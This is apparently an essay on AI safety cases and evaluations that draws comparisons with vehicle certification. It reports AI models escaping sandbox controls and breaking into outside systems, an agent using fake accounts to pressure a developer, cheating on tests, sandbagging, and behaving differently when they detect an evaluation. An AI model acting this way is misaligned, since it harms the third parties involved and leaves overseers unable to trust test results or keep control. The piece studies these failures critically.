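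日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes a failure of this sort at the company in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used an internal service for storing software components both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, so one weak point defeated two separate barriers.

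A developer can instead argue that the model, though capable of harm, almost never attempts it in tests. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower if the tests were designed to provoke the behaviour. The argument also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

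In practice, developers combine these arguments. A company might argue that its model can't help make a new biological weapon, that filters will stop it from helping with cyberattacks, and that it has shown no sign of sabotaging its developer's work. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a convincing result on biology doesn't support the claim about cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish now

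OpenAI doesn't present its current documents as finished safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model improves by trial and error. But it admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

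OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it considers that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can't yet prevent harm on its own. When staff later use the model, it can have access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company relies more on alignment.

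One measure is a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit is a good sub-claim because it is precise and OpenAI can test it repeatedly, but it doesn't cover the time people take to give the order. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

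Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets rules for the reports' contents, for what the company may remove from the public version and for external review. The first report under the current generation of the policy assessed catastrophic risks in light of both the models' capabilities and Anthropic's safeguards. The reports are fairly close to safety cases, because they start with a way harm could happen and weigh the evidence about it.

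In a report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether an AI model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. These disclosures suggest that the report was probably not meant only to reassure.

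By August 2026, the inability argument had weakened for some risks. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can't show that the next one lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic also rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

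The same commentary found that the report lacked a chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks, because they weren't among the four threats in Anthropic's policy. Yet cyberattacks had influenced more of the changes in the report than any other subject, partly because the UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its normal safeguards. The report contained a good deal of evidence about cyberattacks, spread across the sections on misalignment, monitoring and security, but no overall claim that the evidence was supposed to support.

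Developers still do most of the judging of their own arguments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic shows an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers text it has removed from the public version, and asks them whether it was appropriate to remove it.

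OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These groups may well notice problems that OpenAI's staff would miss, but unlike a vehicle approval authority, they don't decide whether the product may go on sale.

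### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the discipline behind them. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which engineers consider safe because of decisions they made throughout the design, with testing as one part of the evidence. Developers instead begin many AI safety cases after they have built the model, and argue that it is safe to release because testers haven't found it doing anything too dangerous.

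A fuller safety case would start earlier. It might explain why the developer removed some material on biological weapons from the training data, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. It would also include a log of hazards, with someone responsible for each, and continue until the model is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that without methods like these, developers can't justify their safety cases by pointing to the success of safety cases in other industries.

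They also question which harms count. One of the 2024 frameworks covers only catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. But a fault that misleads many users without killing anyone is also a hazard, and the same fault might contribute to a catastrophe in a more capable model. At present, the developer usually decides which harms the safety case covers.

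This criticism seems largely right, but the older methods don't transfer easily to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications, known kinds of failure and designs that stay the same between reviews. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a business that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes. Some testing therefore has to happen after development, and developers may have to rewrite their argument in response to the results, not just add to it.

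Still, even without predicting a model's abilities, a developer can record how it chose the training data, who could use the unfinished model and what would make it stop training. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before training continues would at least bring some of these decisions into the safety case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection resembles Leveson's and is strongest where the people who want to release a model also write the case for releasing it.

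## Which certification failures carry over to AI evaluations

Arguments that an AI model is safe to release still depend heavily on evaluations, which can mislead in most of the ways that crash tests and security certificates do. One problem, that a narrow test can have broad legal consequences, has hardly begun to arise for AI because the EU standards that would create a presumption of conformity are late. There is now evidence from AI models on the other problems, and some of it is reassuring.

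### Asking a model what it would do

The cheapest way to test how a model behaves is to give it a questionnaire. The tester describes a situation, lists some possible actions and records which one the model chooses. In one example from the TrustLLM test, the model answers as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how AI agents behave. Agents are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running programs or sending emails. A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few sentences, whereas an agent working in a company might have to pick them out from lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about a software upgrade. The questionnaire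 also ends after one answer, while an agent can take many small steps that each look harmless, adjusting later steps to what happens.

Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young review several studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when working as agents, even without any trick to get around the refusal. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish how large the difference is in current models.

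An incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

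Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and also questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It would therefore have answered a questionnaire about those situations correctly. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

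### Testing a model without its tools

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, can greatly change what the model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. In another, a scaffold raised the share of machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. These were older models, but the results show that testing a model without its scaffold can underestimate what the product can do. If the underestimated ability is dangerous, the product will look safer than it is.

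An AI evaluation, like a Common Criteria certificate, may cover only part of a product, but the certificate's security target lists what the evaluators left out. An AI developer that sells access to a model can't list everything its tests left out, because customers build their own agents around the model, sometimes with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The developer may also update the model after a customer has tested it. Testing with one realistic scaffold is better than testing with none, but the result applies to other scaffolds only if the model behaves similarly in them.

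A mismatch between test conditions and normal use can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. AISI ran its hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The exercise revealed a serious problem with the model, but it can't show how often customers would see the same behaviour with those safeguards in place.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

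LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking people to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick to the public. According to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and revised its rules.

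Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A few companies could test many versions this way and withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 equally good models are scored with some random error, the highest score will average about two standard deviations too high. Real variants differ in quality, so part of a high score is deserved, but the public can't tell how much.

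Companies could also train on data from the leaderboard. Even a limited amount of extra data could raise a model's score on a test made from similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that models were becoming better suited to the leaderboard rather than better in general.

The leaderboard measures what people prefer, so the case is weak evidence about safety. But developers can improve safety narrowly too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. The SUV makers who strengthened only the driver's side made a similarly narrow improvement.

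Some models also try to raise their scores by cheating. In one case AISI describes, staff had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve. A model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the systems running the test, which set off a security alert. AISI reports its cheating counts as minimums because its monitoring may miss some attempts.

There is also good evidence that training for a test can produce real improvements. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. In December 2025 the UK government reported that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a newer model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. The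 testers could still get around the rules of every system they tried.

Both successes came from tests that closely resembled the harm, which was either a past failure or an attack by skilled people. A model trained to choose the right answer for an imaginary babysitter is less likely to improve in the same way.

### Ferrara's definition of an AI defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test, but a model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Ferrara therefore defines a defeat device by what a system does, whatever its makers meant. The definition has three conditions:

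1. Detection. Some measurable property of the input is more or less common in tests than in real use.
2. Concealed change. The system behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the system nor its operators disclose this.
3. Gap. The system does better in tests than in use on the test's stated criterion. In symbols, average score in tests − average score in use ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.

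A chatbot that openly refuses a request because it looks like an attack doesn't meet the definition, since it hides nothing. A model that simply makes more mistakes on unfamiliar questions doesn't meet it either, because no particular property of the input triggers a change.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, can still meet the third condition, because a low score is a pass if a developer will release a model only when it shows no dangerous ability. Ferrara distinguishes the stated criterion, which the model satisfies, from the test's intended purpose of measuring the ability accurately.

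The High Court in London interpreted EU emissions law as requiring intent to make the controls work better during the test. Under that interpretation, behaviour that a model learned by accident might never count as a defeat device. Ferrara's definition avoids this problem, but it does not settle who should be responsible when nobody installed the device deliberately.

The first condition is easy to meet, because nearly every test differs from real use in some measurable way. Whether a case meets the definition therefore depends mostly on the other two. Ferrara lists 30 published cases, of which 19 apparently emerged in training and 11 were engineered. The list doesn't measure how common defeat devices are, since Ferrara included only cases that met the definition.

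Ferrara counts the Llama 4 entry as one of the engineered cases and treats the routing of leaderboard questions to a special version as the detection step. This seems a stretch, because no detection was needed when Meta had sent one version to the leaderboard and released another. A closer comparison is a carmaker that sends a specially prepared car for approval. Meta's label also included the word "Experimental", so it is debatable how much the label concealed.

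### Noticing a test and behaving differently

Evaluation awareness is now very common in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

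A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were wrong.

A model that can recognise a test also does not necessarily think about being tested while taking it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. But its reasoning during the tests mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs designed to provoke scheming and in none of the runs on several ability tests. Such reasoning appeared in 0.018% of real conversations.

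For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% could include transcripts where the model refused to cheat as well as transcripts where it only changed the wording of its answer.

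Experiments that vary what a model is told about its situation are more informative. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Telling them this reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

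peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single task and the sentence that seemed most likely to matter. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models across peralice's wider set of tests, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. This is a warning that a low cheating rate in obvious traps may not carry over to less obvious situations.

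OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with six models all doing worse in an evaluation than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how the models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, and a false objective had the opposite effect to the correct one.

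A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would normally obey. This result would exaggerate the danger, so it wouldn't meet Ferrara's third condition, but it would still mislead a developer who used the test to decide what to fix.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the simulated repeats of AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation isn't real. That seems right, since the same belief did not protect the real developer in July.

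During training, too, a model can become more aware of being tested without a lasting change in its behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines how the o3 model's reasoning changed during training meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 stated that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In one test scenario, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started.

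In another scenario, about falsifying records, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that training and the model's release. Reasoning about tests and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its reasoning about being watched. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell which had happened.

Evidence of deliberate underperformance is mixed. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's December 2025 finding that models could do this when prompted, with no evidence that they did it spontaneously. OpenAI reports that the released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of runs in a scenario where it learned that a high score would block its deployment. Nobody told the model to do badly, but the scenario gave it an unusually clear reason to.

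AISI and Anthropic have studied the same incident but still disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in repeats of the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being tested, which a pass rate alone can't distinguish.

### What makes AI models easier to test than cars

A crash test destroys the car, but a developer can run a model through the same situation thousands of times and change one detail each time. This mainly takes computing time and work to check the answers.

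Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this advantage to build something like an on-road test. They took real ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use and compared the results with their forecasts.

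GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Real messages apparently contain few cues that a model could use to detect a test, just as Volkswagen's software detected none on ordinary roads.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can often fix.

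Repeating a test isn't always easy, however, and the most dangerous abilities may be the hardest to test both realistically and safely. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

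Researchers can also examine and change a model's internal activity. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified patterns of activity associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened directly. It suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. But suppressing such a pattern may also have other effects. Unlike a car with a defeat device, a model has no readable line of code for detecting tests. Ferrara considers finding the equivalent mechanism in a full-sized model a major unsolved problem.

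### What makes them harder

Car safety researchers could check IIHS ratings against a decade of road deaths. AI companies replace their models too quickly to build up such a long record for each one. The conversations in OpenAI's study came from four successive models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. A developer can learn from the previous model's record, but only to the extent that the new model behaves similarly.

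AI models also have few agreed requirements to meet. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often judge an AI system by comparing it with a person or an older system that nobody certified. Finding that the AI system is no worse is useful, but it sets no limit on harm if the older system was unsafe.

Every copy of a model has the same flaws. This is also true of cars built to a faulty type-approved design, but the fault matters only when a car meets certain conditions. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it online, and others can use it on the same model that day. The Infineon chips in Estonia's identity cards are a closer comparison than cars. An AI company can update a model that it runs on its own servers for all users at once, but it can't update copies that people have downloaded.

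### Rewriting a claim that a model is safe to release

Suppose a company says its new programming agent "is safe to release because it passed our evaluations." The company chose 3,000 tasks at random from its employees' recent work, and the agent completed them without taking a prohibited action, such as deleting files without permission. Outside testers spent 200 hours trying to make it write working malware and failed. All the tests used the company's own tools and filters.

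These results support a narrower claim:

> In November, version 4.1 of the agent, running with the company's own tools and filters, took no prohibited action in 3,000 programming tasks sampled from employees' work. If future tasks resemble these and the agent behaves the same way outside tests, its rate of prohibited actions is probably below one in 1,000. Outside testers tried for 200 hours to make it write working malicious software and could not.

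The limit of one prohibited action in 1,000 tasks comes from the rule of three, with 95% confidence. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that limit would allow up to 1,000 prohibited actions a day. The test can't establish how severe those actions would be, and they could range from losing a draft to wiping a company's database.

To get back to the original claim, the company has to fill in the missing steps.

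| Missing step | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Customers' tasks and tools resemble the tested ones | Tests on a sample of customers' work with common outside tools, then a comparison with actual use |
| Later versions behave like version 4.1 | New tests after each update, with a rule for which changes cancel the old result |
| The agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Matching results from tests and real use, plus experiments that change what the agent believes about its situation |
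| Determined attackers will also fail | Attempts by people with as much skill, time and money as likely attackers have |
| The agent won't cause a rare disaster | Limits on what the agent can reach, and proof that staff can detect and stop a dangerous action in time |
| The remaining harm is acceptable | An estimate of the damage from each kind of failure, and a named person who accepts the risk |

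The company could do some of this within days, such as rerunning its 3,000 tasks with different tools. It is much harder to show that the agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test, because the company needs records of real use for comparison, and a new model has none. The company could collect some through a limited release with few users, close monitoring and no agent access to anything the company can't restore.

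The last row isn't really a question for evaluators, because even with perfect evidence about every failure rate, someone has to decide how much harm is worth accepting in return for the agent's benefits.

### Whether evaluations are still the best evidence

The usual defence of evaluations is that everything else a developer could rely on before release is worse. Williams and colleagues' study provides a partial check of this claim by comparing several ways of predicting how a new model will behave.

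One method was a conventional evaluation using difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of 13 cases, hardly better than chance. The simulation built from ordinary conversations was correct in 12 of the 13.

Another method assumed, without any evaluation of GPT-5.4, that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than this method for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it didn't do better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation had a clearer advantage where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast in eight of 11 cases. This counts in its favour because developers most need a warning when something has changed, though the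 numbers are small.

So the defence holds for only some evaluations. A test that resembles actual use can reveal common problems that a developer would otherwise discover only after release. A collection of difficult prompts can still show how a model fails under pressure, but it seems a poor way to predict how often users will encounter a problem.

Even the better method is unlikely to catch very rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten. For harms like these, strict limits on the model's access are probably better evidence of safety than another million simulated conversations without a catastrophe.

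Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence often depends on private conversations that only the developer holds. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. At least for chatbots, that is accurate enough for an outside group to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's figures. Nobody has yet shown that public data would work as well for agents.
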